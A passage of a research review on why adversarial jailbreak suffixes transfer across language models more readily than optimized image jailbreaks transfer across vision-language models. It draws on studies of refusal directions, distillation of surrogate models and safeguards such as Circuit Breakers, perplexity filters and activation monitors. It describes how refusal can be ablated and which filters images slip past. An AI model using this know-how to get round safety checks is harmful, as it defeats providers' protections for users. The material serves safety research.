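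The finished suffix is text, so each target model splits it with its own tokenizer. Suffixes transferred to models with other vocabularies, and they kept more than half of their effect in the experiment that broke up Vicuna's usual tokens.

Hofer and colleagues point out that, even on the surrogate, the tokens GCG finds may change when they are converted to text and tokenized again as part of the full prompt. Their program therefore rejects any swap whose resulting tokens would change this way.

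A shared tokenizer doesn't guarantee transfer either. Llama 2 7B and 13B use the same tokenizer, yet suffixes failed to transfer between them. Matching token boundaries may help somewhat, but transfer must also depend on something else the models have in common.

### Patterns in the training data

The best-developed explanation of shared weaknesses comes from research on image classifiers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that a classifier learns any pattern that helps predict the right label, including patterns that people can't see. Two classifiers trained on similar pictures tend to learn the same patterns, so an attack that manipulates one of these patterns can fool both classifiers.

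Take two categories with labels *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. A feature *f* is any number computed from a picture *x*, such as a score for pointed ears. The feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still agrees after an attacker has made the most damaging change δ that the rules allow:

$$\text{useful: }\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,y f(x)\,]>0,\qquad \text{robust: }\ \mathbb{E}\,\big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\big]>0.$$

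Suppose ear shape has an average agreement of 0.8 and the attacker can reduce it to 0.7, where it is still useful. A faint texture might have an average agreement of 0.3 that the attacker can reduce by 0.5, to −0.2, so that it indicates the wrong category. Ordinary training uses both features because both help on unaltered pictures.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether these fragile features are real patterns in the data. They altered each training picture slightly so that an existing classifier assigned it to a different category, then relabeled the picture with that category. For example, a picture that still looked like a dog to people was now labeled "cat". They trained a new classifier on only these pictures and tested it on unaltered, correctly labeled ones. The table shows the new classifier's accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 and on a reduced version of ImageNet, a larger collection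 of photographs.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, new label chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, new label fixed for each category | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the strongest evidence because the visible content there consistently points to the wrong answer. A classifier that learned to call every visible dog a cat would fail on ordinary dogs, so the correct answers must come from the nearly invisible changes.

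The same experiment links these features to transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on images altered to fool one classifier. The designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by that classifier's adversarial images. Nakkiran, whom they cite, constructed adversarial images that do not transfer and found that a classifier could not learn the task from them. So there seem to be at least two kinds of adversarial image. Some exploit patterns in the data and tend to transfer, while others exploit quirks of one network and don't.

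*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that the fragile features depend on the same underlying patterns as the robust ones. If so, an adversarial change that looks like noise to a person may be a faint version of something recognizable.

### Does the same explanation work for text?

Ilyas and colleagues studied only image classifiers. Zou and colleagues mention the Ilyas theory as a possible explanation for the transfer of suffixes, but don't test it. They also suggest that some transfer may be normal among language models trained on similar sources, since their suffixes had some effect on Bard and Claude, whose design and training probably differ a lot from Vicuna's.

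The theory is easy to adapt to text. Written material contains many instructions followed by replies that carry them out, and chat training adds more. GCG searches for strings that make an agreeable reply more likely. A string that resembles an instruction, even a garbled one, could have that effect on any model trained on such material.

The recognizable phrases in some of Zou and colleagues' suffixes fit this idea. One is roughly an instruction to restate the first sentence with a word of agreement. The search found this readable request even though it started from an arbitrary string and had only noisy gradients to guide it. But another fragment, which mentions grammar and punctuation, has no clear meaning as an instruction. The paper doesn't compare how well readable and unreadable suffixes transfer, so these examples show that a search can find meaningful text, but not that the meaning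 causes the transfer.

If a suffix does work like an instruction, the instruction seems to concern the form of the reply more than its subject. Ball generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four open models, then tried each suffix on the other requests to the same model. The similarity between requests explained less than 5% of the variation in success on every model, whereas a suffix that depended on the subject of its original request should have worked best on similar ones. This result fits a general instruction to agree, but it would also fit a meaningless string that disrupts refusals.

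Earlier work offers some support for the role of training text. Zou and colleagues cite a study by Jones and colleagues, who searched for three-token prompts that made GPT-2 produce toxic text. About half of these prompts also worked on davinci-002, a later OpenAI model. GPT-2 came out in 2019, years before ChatGPT, so its weaknesses can't have come from training on a chatbot's answers. However, both models came from OpenAI and might share more than similar training text. GPT-2 also had no refusal training for the attack to overcome.

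A cleaner experiment would be to train several small language models from scratch, vary how much training text they share, give them identical refusal training, and measure whether suffixes transfer better between models that share more of it. Without such an experiment, the claim that shared training data explains suffix transfer rests mostly on an analogy with classifiers.

### Models that learned from another model's answers

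The training text that language models share includes text written by other models. Vicuna learned from ChatGPT's answers, and Zou and colleagues call it in some sense a distilled version of GPT-3.5. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the answers of another, the teacher. Earlier research on image classifiers found that attacks transfer better between a student and its teacher than between independent models.

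This could explain why suffixes made mostly on Vicuna broke GPT-3.5 much more often than Claude 2. Claude 2 may have resisted because none of the surrogates was trained to imitate it, in which case suffixes made on a better surrogate would have broken it more often. Zou and colleagues propose distilling Claude and GPT-4 in the same way to see whether attacks on those models improve.

Their paper contains part of such a test, though they don't discuss it. One chart shows the average success of suffixes from different surrogates against a set of closed models, and the best surrogates are Llama models fine-tuned on Claude's answers. Because the chart averages over targets, it doesn't show whether these suffixes did better on Claude in particular. If they did better on every target, the surrogates' imitation of Claude wouldn't be a good explanation for their success, because it should help mainly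 against Claude.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) ran a more controlled test in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, which also appeared as *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*. They chose three pairs of models from different families and trained the student in each pair on the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. In one pair, Qwen 2.5 14B was the student and Gemma 2 27B was the teacher. They added 5,120 of the student's own refusals to the training data so that it would keep refusing harmful requests, and they never sent the teacher a harmful request during this training.

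They then ran GCG on the student before and after training and tried the suffixes on the teacher. In all three pairs, the suffixes made on the trained student worked better. A fixed set of other jailbreaks also transferred better. Fine-tuning on answers doesn't replace a model's tokenizer, so a growing overlap in vocabulary can't explain the change. An attacker could therefore use harmless conversations with a closed model to help make an open model a better surrogate for it.

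There is some doubt about the cause because Angell and colleagues average the teacher's scores only over jailbreaks that scored above a threshold on the student. The extra training on refusals may have made the student harder to break. If so, only stronger jailbreaks would pass the threshold, and these would probably do better on any target. Testing the same jailbreaks on an unrelated third model would help separate the two explanations. The scores also count the best of ten replies, which favors attacks that succeed only occasionally.

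A model trained to imitate another model's answers doesn't always acquire the original's resistance to attack. Meade and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 this way, and GCG broke it much sooner than the original. Suffixes found on an imitator may therefore exploit weaknesses that the original doesn't have.

A fine-tuned model is more closely related to its original than an imitation is, because it starts from the original's weights. *One Leak Away* (2025) examined models that developers had fine-tuned from the same open model. It used the original model's internal vectors to predict which jailbreaks would carry over to a fine-tuned version not used to build the predictor. For models fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B's chat model, predictions based on vectors from the fifteenth layer or later were right about 75% of the time or more. Always predicting the more common outcome would be right at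 least 50% of the time, and possibly much more often, so the figure is hard to judge without knowing what share of jailbreaks carried over.

### Do models converge on the same representations?

Models might also come to resemble each other without copying. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their training objective and whether they learn from images or text. It suggests three causes: a model that has to do many tasks has fewer workable ways to represent the world, a larger model is more likely to find one of them, and training favors simple solutions. If jailbreaks exploit features of these shared representations, they should transfer better as models improve.

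Huh and colleagues compared two models by giving both the same inputs and listing each input's nearest neighbors in each model, meaning the other inputs with the most similar internal vectors. The similarity score is the average share of neighbors the two lists have in common. Among 78 vision models, those that did better on a range of tasks were more similar to each other. The researchers also compared language models with vision models, using captions for the first and the matching pictures for the second. Language models that were better at predicting text were more similar to the vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, so most neighbors still differed. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

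Part of the reported convergence may come from the way researchers measure it. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) compared each similarity score with scores computed after shuffling one model's inputs, which destroys any real correspondence. They found that many measures rise with the number of dimensions even when two models have nothing in common. Searching for the best match among many pairs of layers inflates the scores further, especially for deep models. After correction, measures of overall geometry such as CKA showed little convergence. Models still agreed on which inputs were nearest neighbors, but the exact distances between those neighbors didn't converge.

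This correction also affects the comparison of models' internal vectors by Gupta and colleagues. They calculated CKA from only 100 texts on models with thousands of dimensions. For *n* texts and two unrelated sets of random vectors with *d* independent entries, CKA comes to about

$$\frac{d}{d+n}=\frac{4096}{4096+100}\approx 0.98.$$

Real internal vectors vary in far fewer independent directions, so their baseline CKA is lower. Some pairs of models in the study scored only about 0.4. But a CKA of 0.99 from so few texts is still weak evidence that two independent models have nearly the same structure.

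Researchers still disagree about what converges. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that models agree about relations across the whole data set as well as among close neighbors, but agree much less when numerical distances must also match. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the apparent agreement may be spurious correlation, and that agreement alone wouldn't prove that models are recovering the structure of reality. Suffix transfer doesn't depend on whether they are, because two models could learn the same misleading regularity from the internet, and a suffix that exploited it could work on both.

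### Can similarity predict transfer?

Angell and colleagues used a nearest-neighbor measure of the kind that held up best under the correction. They took vectors for 10,000 harmless prompts from a layer 80% of the way through each model and found the 100 nearest neighbors of each prompt. Their score divides the number of neighbor pairs that both models have by the number that at least one of them has. In the Gemma and Qwen pair, distillation raised it from 0.28 to 0.42. If two models share *m* of 100 neighbors on average, the score is

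$$\frac{m}{200-m},$$

so the increase corresponds to going from about 44 shared neighbors to 59. Unrelated models would share about one by chance.

Among 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, Angell and colleagues found no pair with high similarity and poor transfer, though suffixes transferred well between some dissimilar pairs. The relationship between similarity and transfer was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

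"Good transfer" here means that a jailbreak's average score on one model (the source) is a good predictor of whether it succeeds on another (the target). For each pair of models, the researchers measured this as the probability that a jailbreak that succeeded on the target had a higher score on the source than one that failed. This probability can be high even if few jailbreaks succeed on the target, as long as those few also score highest on the source. It therefore shows whether two models are vulnerable to the same jailbreaks, but not how vulnerable they are.

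The 33 jailbreak methods in this comparison also included many besides optimized suffixes. Encodings and translations, for example, work only if the model can understand the disguised request, so models of similar ability may be vulnerable to the same ones. The similar pairs may also often have come from one family, with related training data and tokenizers. The distillation experiment gives better evidence about suffixes because it changed the similarity of models from different families.

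A similarity score between two models is also the same in both directions, but suffixes can transfer better in one direction than the other. Ball found that suffixes made on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen 2.5 than the reverse, and describes Qwen as less strongly aligned. Angell and colleagues average the two directions, which hides such differences. Similarity may help determine whether a suffix affects another model, but whether the effect is enough to jailbreak that model also depends on how strongly it refuses.

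### Why the same sharing doesn't rescue images

Vision models converge too, so convergence alone can't explain why images transfer worse than suffixes. Many open VLMs even use the same public encoder, with identical weights. Schaeffer and colleagues found that images still failed to transfer between VLMs that shared an encoder. Suffixes can work on models that share no weights, so by this measure they had less shared structure to exploit than the images did.

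Each VLM uses its own projector and training to connect the image encoder to its language model, but the language model processes a suffix the same way as the text it learned from. Two models may learn to respond similarly to instructions even though their weights are different.

The theory of Ilyas and colleagues suggests that the image search has few shared patterns to exploit. Training pictures contain many patterns associated with "dog" or "cake", which content-altering images can use, but few associated with agreement to a harmful request. Written instructions in pictures are an exception, which is consistent with the letter-like patterns in UltraBreak. When the search finds no such shared pattern, it can still exploit a quirk of the surrogate, as in Nakkiran's images that don't transfer.

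Models that start from the same weights may inherit the same quirks, so an attack that exploits a quirk can transfer between them. This would explain why image jailbreaks partly worked on further-trained versions of the same VLM but not on independently built ones. Suffixes could exploit both inherited quirks and patterns in widely shared training text, while most image jailbreaks would have only the quirks to exploit.

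This is an inference from several lines of research, and it would be hard to test the way Ilyas and colleagues tested their claim. They could check a classifier against ordinary pictures with known labels, but no such set of pictures exists for which the correct label is "comply".

Shared text also can't explain why some models resist suffixes. Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-5 presumably learned from much of the same public writing as the models that suffixes broke, and all of them can follow instructions. If a suffix works by resembling an instruction to agree, these models should recognize it too. Their later training must make them refuse anyway, or a filter must stop the request before it reaches them.

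## Do suffixes and images get past refusal in different ways?

A suffix and an image could both get a harmful answer from the same model by changing different things inside it. For example, one might weaken the process that produces refusals while the other only forces the first few words of the reply. If suffixes, but not images, exploit a weakness in refusal that many models share, that would help explain why suffixes transfer better. Researchers can look for this difference because a model's tendency to refuse shows up in its internal vectors.

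### Finding a refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, gave chat models 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the internal vectors at the end of each prompt, just before the reply begins. Call these vectors $h_i$ for the harmful instructions and $b_j$ for the harmless ones. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

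$$r=\frac{1}{128}\sum_{i}h_i-\frac{1}{128}\sum_{j}b_j.$$

Each layer and token position gives its own candidate for *r*. The researchers tested the candidates on other instructions and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing little else.

To remove the direction, they subtracted from every internal vector *x* the part that lies along *r*. With $\hat r$ as *r* scaled to length 1,

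$$x'=x-(x\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r.$$

If $\hat r$ is (1, 0), for example, the vector (5, 1) becomes (0, 1). Removing the $\hat r$ component largely disabled refusal of harmful requests in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Adding *r* made the models refuse harmless requests. One model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Removing the refusal direction doesn't always work so well. When Arditi and colleagues permanently removed it from Llama 2 7B, the jailbreak succeeded on 79.9% of harmful requests, but on only 22.6% when the prompt included the model's default safety instructions. They also caution that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

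*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) later found groups of up to five perpendicular directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 whose combinations also control refusal. An attack could therefore weaken refusal in a way that measuring a single direction would only partly capture.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, calculated a separate refusal direction for each of 11 sets of requests, including harmful requests, unclear ones and ones beyond a model's abilities. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any of them raised refusals in much the same way, but models still refused about 30 to 50% of the requests unrelated to safety after the safety direction was removed.

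The most important correction for jailbreaks is to distinguish refusal from harmfulness. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) found that in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2, the vector at the last word of a request mainly reflects whether the request is harmful, while the vector at the end of the whole prompt mainly reflects whether the model will refuse. The tokens between these two positions come from the chat template, and removing them lowered Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96% to 59%.

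Zhao, Huang and colleagues confirmed the distinction between harmfulness and refusal by asking models whether a harmless request, such as how to "kill the lights", could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from no to yes, whereas the answer stayed no when they added the refusal direction. A jailbreak can therefore reduce refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful internally, and they report that some jailbreaks do this.

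### What suffixes do to refusal

Arditi and colleagues examined one suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B, with 128 harmful requests. The requests strongly activated the refusal direction, and adding a random string of the same length hardly changed this. Adding the adversarial suffix reduced the activation to about the level of harmless requests. The suffix also affected the eight attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally draw on the harmful instruction, but with the suffix present they drew more on the suffix.

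They contrast this with an earlier study in which suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. The two results are compatible if models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. However, *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which breaks internal vectors into smaller features, suggests the separation isn't complete. Certain suffix tokens affected refusal features in much the same way as turning down features linked to harm did.

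Ball provides the larger test and measures three quantities for each pair of request and suffix. The first is how strongly the request alone activates the refusal direction. The second, the suffix push, is how much the suffix lowers that activation. The third is how far the suffix moves the request's internal vector in all other directions. For example, suppose the refusal direction is (1, 0) and a suffix moves a request's vector from (5, 1) to (2, 5). The request's activation is then 5, the suffix push is 3, and the shift in other directions is 4.

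The table shows how each quantity is associated with success, first on its own and then controlling for the other two. An increase of one standard deviation in a quantity multiplies the odds of success by $e^{\beta}$, where β is its coefficient. Values in parentheses are not statistically significant.

| Quantity | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request's activation, alone | (0.31) | −1.54 | (0.08) | (0.07) |
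| Request's activation, jointly | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | (−0.18) |
| Suffix push, alone | 2.59 | 2.87 | 3.56 | 1.28 |
| Suffix push, jointly | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Shift in other directions, alone | 1.44 | 0.08 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
| Shift in other directions, jointly | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

The push has a large effect on every model. Considered alone, a one-standard-deviation increase in the push multiplies the odds of success by 3.6 on Llama 3.2 and by about 35 on Llama 2. After accounting for the push, the shift in other directions helps on two models and hurts on the other two, so these results don't support a general rule about that shift.

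The request's own activation predicts success by itself only on Vicuna. It matters on three models in the joint analysis, probably because the activation left after adding the suffix equals the request's activation minus the suffix's push. For a given push, a request that starts closer to refusal also ends closer to it. The joint result is roughly what we would expect if success depends mostly on how much activation remains.

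However, nearly all of this evidence concerns universality, since the 990,000 pairs per model test suffixes on new requests to the model they were optimized on. Ball analyzed transfer between only two models, with 9,900 pairs in each direction. From Llama 3.2 to Qwen, all three quantities had significant effects, and the push was again important (1.34). From Qwen to Llama 3.2, too few attacks succeeded to show any effect.

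Ball also measures the push inside the attacked model, after the suffix has acted and just before the reply. A strong link with compliance is therefore unsurprising, and it doesn't explain why a suffix optimized on one model would reduce activation along the refusal direction in another. Shared training text or similar representations might explain that.

The interventions had small effects. Ball had Vicuna rephrase each request ten times and compared changes in refusal activation with changes in the suffixes' success. The correlations were in the expected direction but weak, at −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2, so activation changes explain about 1% and 3% of the variation. A second intervention changed GCG's objective on Llama 3.2. Rewarding a larger push away from refusal raised average success from 1.4% to 2.1%, and rewarding a larger shift in other directions raised it from 1.5%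 to 2.7%. Both gains come from the best of six settings, and the strongest settings did worse than the ordinary objective. These suffixes were also tested only on the model they were made for.

### What images do to refusal

Ordinary pictures can also lower a model's refusal activation. In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) gave LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 requests with a related picture, and the same requests with a written caption in place of the picture. They trained a simple classifier on the models' internal vectors to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. It was right about 90% of the time on text, but it labeled about 70% of harmful requests as safe when they came with pictures.

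The researchers then measured how closely the change a picture caused in the models' vectors aligned with the direction from harmful to harmless text, which is the refusal direction reversed. The cosine was above 0.7 for harmful requests that the models answered and below 0.2 for those they refused. Even a blank picture moved the vectors somewhat toward the harmless side. When the researchers removed the part of the change along this direction, the success rate of FigStep's pictures of written text on LLaVA-1.5 fell from 62.4% to 8.5%. This drop is better evidence of cause than the cosines, although the study counted successes by matching refusal phrases.

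These pictures show that an image can affect the same direction as a suffix. Their pixels were not optimized, though, so they don't show that optimized image jailbreaks work this way.

In Qwen3-VL-32B, a newer model, Azulay and colleagues found a strong refusal signal in the late layers when the picture contained a harmful object. The signal almost disappeared when they replaced the object with a harmless one and left the model to infer what the request was about. So images as well as text can trigger refusal in this model, and the attack works by keeping the harmful object out of the picture.

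The kind of task also matters. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared harmful requests to locate something in a picture with matched questions about the picture. The requests to locate something produced internal vectors closer to those of harmless text, and further safety training moved these vectors toward the harmful side.

Researchers disagree about why VLMs refuse less than the language models they are built on. Zou, Kang and colleagues cite one study that attributes this to forgetting during visual training and harmful examples in the training data. They also cite two that found the backbone's safety on text almost unchanged, which would mean that refusal still works but images often fail to trigger it. A third explanation is that refusal training covers only the vectors of real words, so it can fail on image vectors. Replacing image vectors with the vectors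 of actual tokens considerably reduced unsafe replies, which supports this explanation.

A picture doesn't always weaken refusal, however. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, attached the same blank picture to 100 harmless requests that sound harmful and to 100 harmful ones. The table gives percentages without and with the picture.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
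|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 → 63 | 18 → 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12 → 46 | 6 → 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11 → 34 | 11 → 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 → 13 | 14 → 13 |

On two open VLMs, the blank picture instead raised the success rate of harmful requests by 33 and 39 points. An image's color, content and size also changed refusal rates on some models, though they were unrelated to the request.

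An image jailbreak may therefore start at a disadvantage if it is made on a model that pictures make more compliant and then used on a closed model that pictures make more cautious. This could partly explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied less often with UltraBreak than with plain requests. It is another reason to use a picture as the baseline, because a comparison with the plain request can hide a real effect of the optimized pixels. However, Zhang and colleagues did not test natural photographs or optimized images.

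### Suppressing refusal or forcing an opening

The usual objective rewards an opening that agrees to the request, and an image can make that opening more likely in two ways. It can lower the refusal signal, so the model answers as it would a harmless request. It can also raise the probability of particular words, such as "Sure", while the refusal signal stays strong, in which case the model might begin with "Sure" and then refuse or write something unrelated.

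Results from Chameleon provide some indirect evidence that making "Sure" likely isn't enough to disable refusal. Images optimized for that word alone did far worse than those optimized for a fuller opening, when the two should have worked about equally well if "Sure" were enough. Rando and colleagues don't report how often the weaker images produced "Sure" and then failed, which would have been the most direct sign of a forced opening.

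The best universal images don't seem to force the model to output one fixed string, because they also worked on most new requests, and each of those called for a different opening. A general increase in the model's tendency to answer explains this more easily than a memorized sentence does, but the images may cause that increase without suppressing the same direction that suffixes suppress.

Rando and colleagues used 20 text requests to find a refusal direction in Chameleon-7B. Removing it made the model answer 81.3% of new harmful requests, more than any of their images or suffixes achieved. They could not find such a direction from image inputs with the same method. Chameleon might represent refusal differently when an image is present, or the method might not suit those inputs.

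A direct test would compare one VLM's refusal activation when each prompt is paired with an ordinary picture, an optimized image, a random string or an adversarial suffix. If the optimized image and the suffix lowered the activation equally, that would suggest they get past refusal in the same way. If the image left the activation high but still produced harmful answers, it would have to work differently. Rando and colleagues tested both attacks on the same model but compared only their success, while the studies of refusal activations used either suffixes or unoptimized pictures.

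### A text defense that stops images

The best evidence that suffixes and images get past refusal in the same way comes from a defense called Circuit Breakers. It trains a model to disrupt the internal vectors that normally accompany harmful output, so that the model can't continue with a harmful answer. Rando and colleagues applied it to Chameleon-7B using only text, then optimized new images and suffixes against the protected model. The table gives success rates in percent on 80 requests, with the tokenizer shortcut in place for the images.

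| Attack | Original model | With Circuit Breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Separate image for each request, first version | 71.3 | 0.0 |
| Separate image for each request, second version | 70.0 | 3.8 |
| Separate suffix for each request | 63.8 | 10.0 |
| One image made with 20 requests, second version | 72.5 | 10.0 |
| One suffix made with 20 requests | 46.3 | 1.3 |
| Refusal direction removed, 20 requests | 81.3 | 5.0 |

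The defense had no optimized images to learn from, but it stopped images at least as well as suffixes when each request had its own attack. When a single universal attack was used for all requests, the image got past the defense more often than the suffix. These differences amount to only a few requests, so the table doesn't show that either kind of attack is harder to stop.

Images and suffixes must therefore produce something similar inside Chameleon, but this could be the harmful answer itself. Circuit Breakers acts on the internal vectors that accompany harmful output, so it can stop an attack regardless of how it got past refusal. The last row supports this reading, because the defense also stopped the attack that removes the refusal direction, which changes the model's internal vectors directly, without any suffix or image.

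Some of the protection may have come from damage to the model's ability to answer anything under attack. The protected model often produced gibberish, and Rando and colleagues did not count replies with more than 15 special characters as successful attacks. With images made for individual requests, the model refused only about two-thirds of the time, so many of the other failed attacks produced neither a refusal nor a harmful answer.

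Evidence that suffixes and images get past refusal in different ways is also limited. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) cites work finding that text and images share safety-related neurons unevenly, and other work finding that the refusal signal collapses in the middle layers when the text and the picture conflict. These findings suggest that images can affect refusal in ways text alone doesn't, but they don't concern optimized jailbreaks.

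Even if suffixes and images got past refusal in the same way, they wouldn't necessarily transfer equally well. An image may lower activation along the refusal direction in the surrogate, as a suffix does, but have no effect on it in a VLM whose encoder and projector respond differently to the same pixels. The attacks would then differ in how they reach the refusal direction, even if they have the same effect on it when they succeed.

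### Safeguards around closed models

A provider can use an input classifier to screen requests before the model answers, and an output classifier to screen answers before the user sees them. Suffixes and image jailbreaks are both meant to elicit a written answer, so an output classifier can check the answers in the same way. An input classifier that takes only text would receive a suffix but not the contents of an image.

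That gap matters most for attacks such as FigStep, which put the harmful request in the image. A typical image jailbreak leaves the request in plain text, where a text classifier can check it. A suffix usually does too, but its tokens might cause the classifier to misclassify the request. An image can't affect a classifier that receives only text.

A simple perplexity filter would affect the two attacks differently. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model, and the filter blocks prompts whose perplexity is too high. On Chameleon with Circuit Breakers, suffixes made for individual requests raised average perplexity per token by 2.51 over the plain prompts. Image jailbreaks had a perplexity 1.14 to 1.21 lower than prompts with ordinary pictures, so the filter would not catch them. Rando and colleagues could measure perplexity for images only because Chameleon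 predicts image tokens. Adapter VLMs do not, so the filter can't check their image inputs.

A provider could also monitor the model's internal vectors. Zhao, Huang and colleagues built a monitor from the harmfulness signal, and across several kinds of text jailbreak it detected harmful requests about as well as or better than Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. The monitor can work when a jailbreak suppresses refusal but leaves the harmfulness signal in place. A monitor trained only on text might miss many requests with pictures, though, since the classifier labeled most of those requests as safe on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. Circuit Breakers shows that text training can sometimes protect against images too, so providers would have to test each safeguard on images.

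Zhang and colleagues ran Gemma 3 12B, an open model, both on their own server and through a commercial host, so they could partly separate the host's filters from the model's own refusals. Refusal rates differed by at most three points between the server and the host, and the blank picture raised them by seven points on both. For this model, the extra refusals came from the model itself. The test used harmless requests, so it doesn't show what the host's safeguards would do with a jailbreak.
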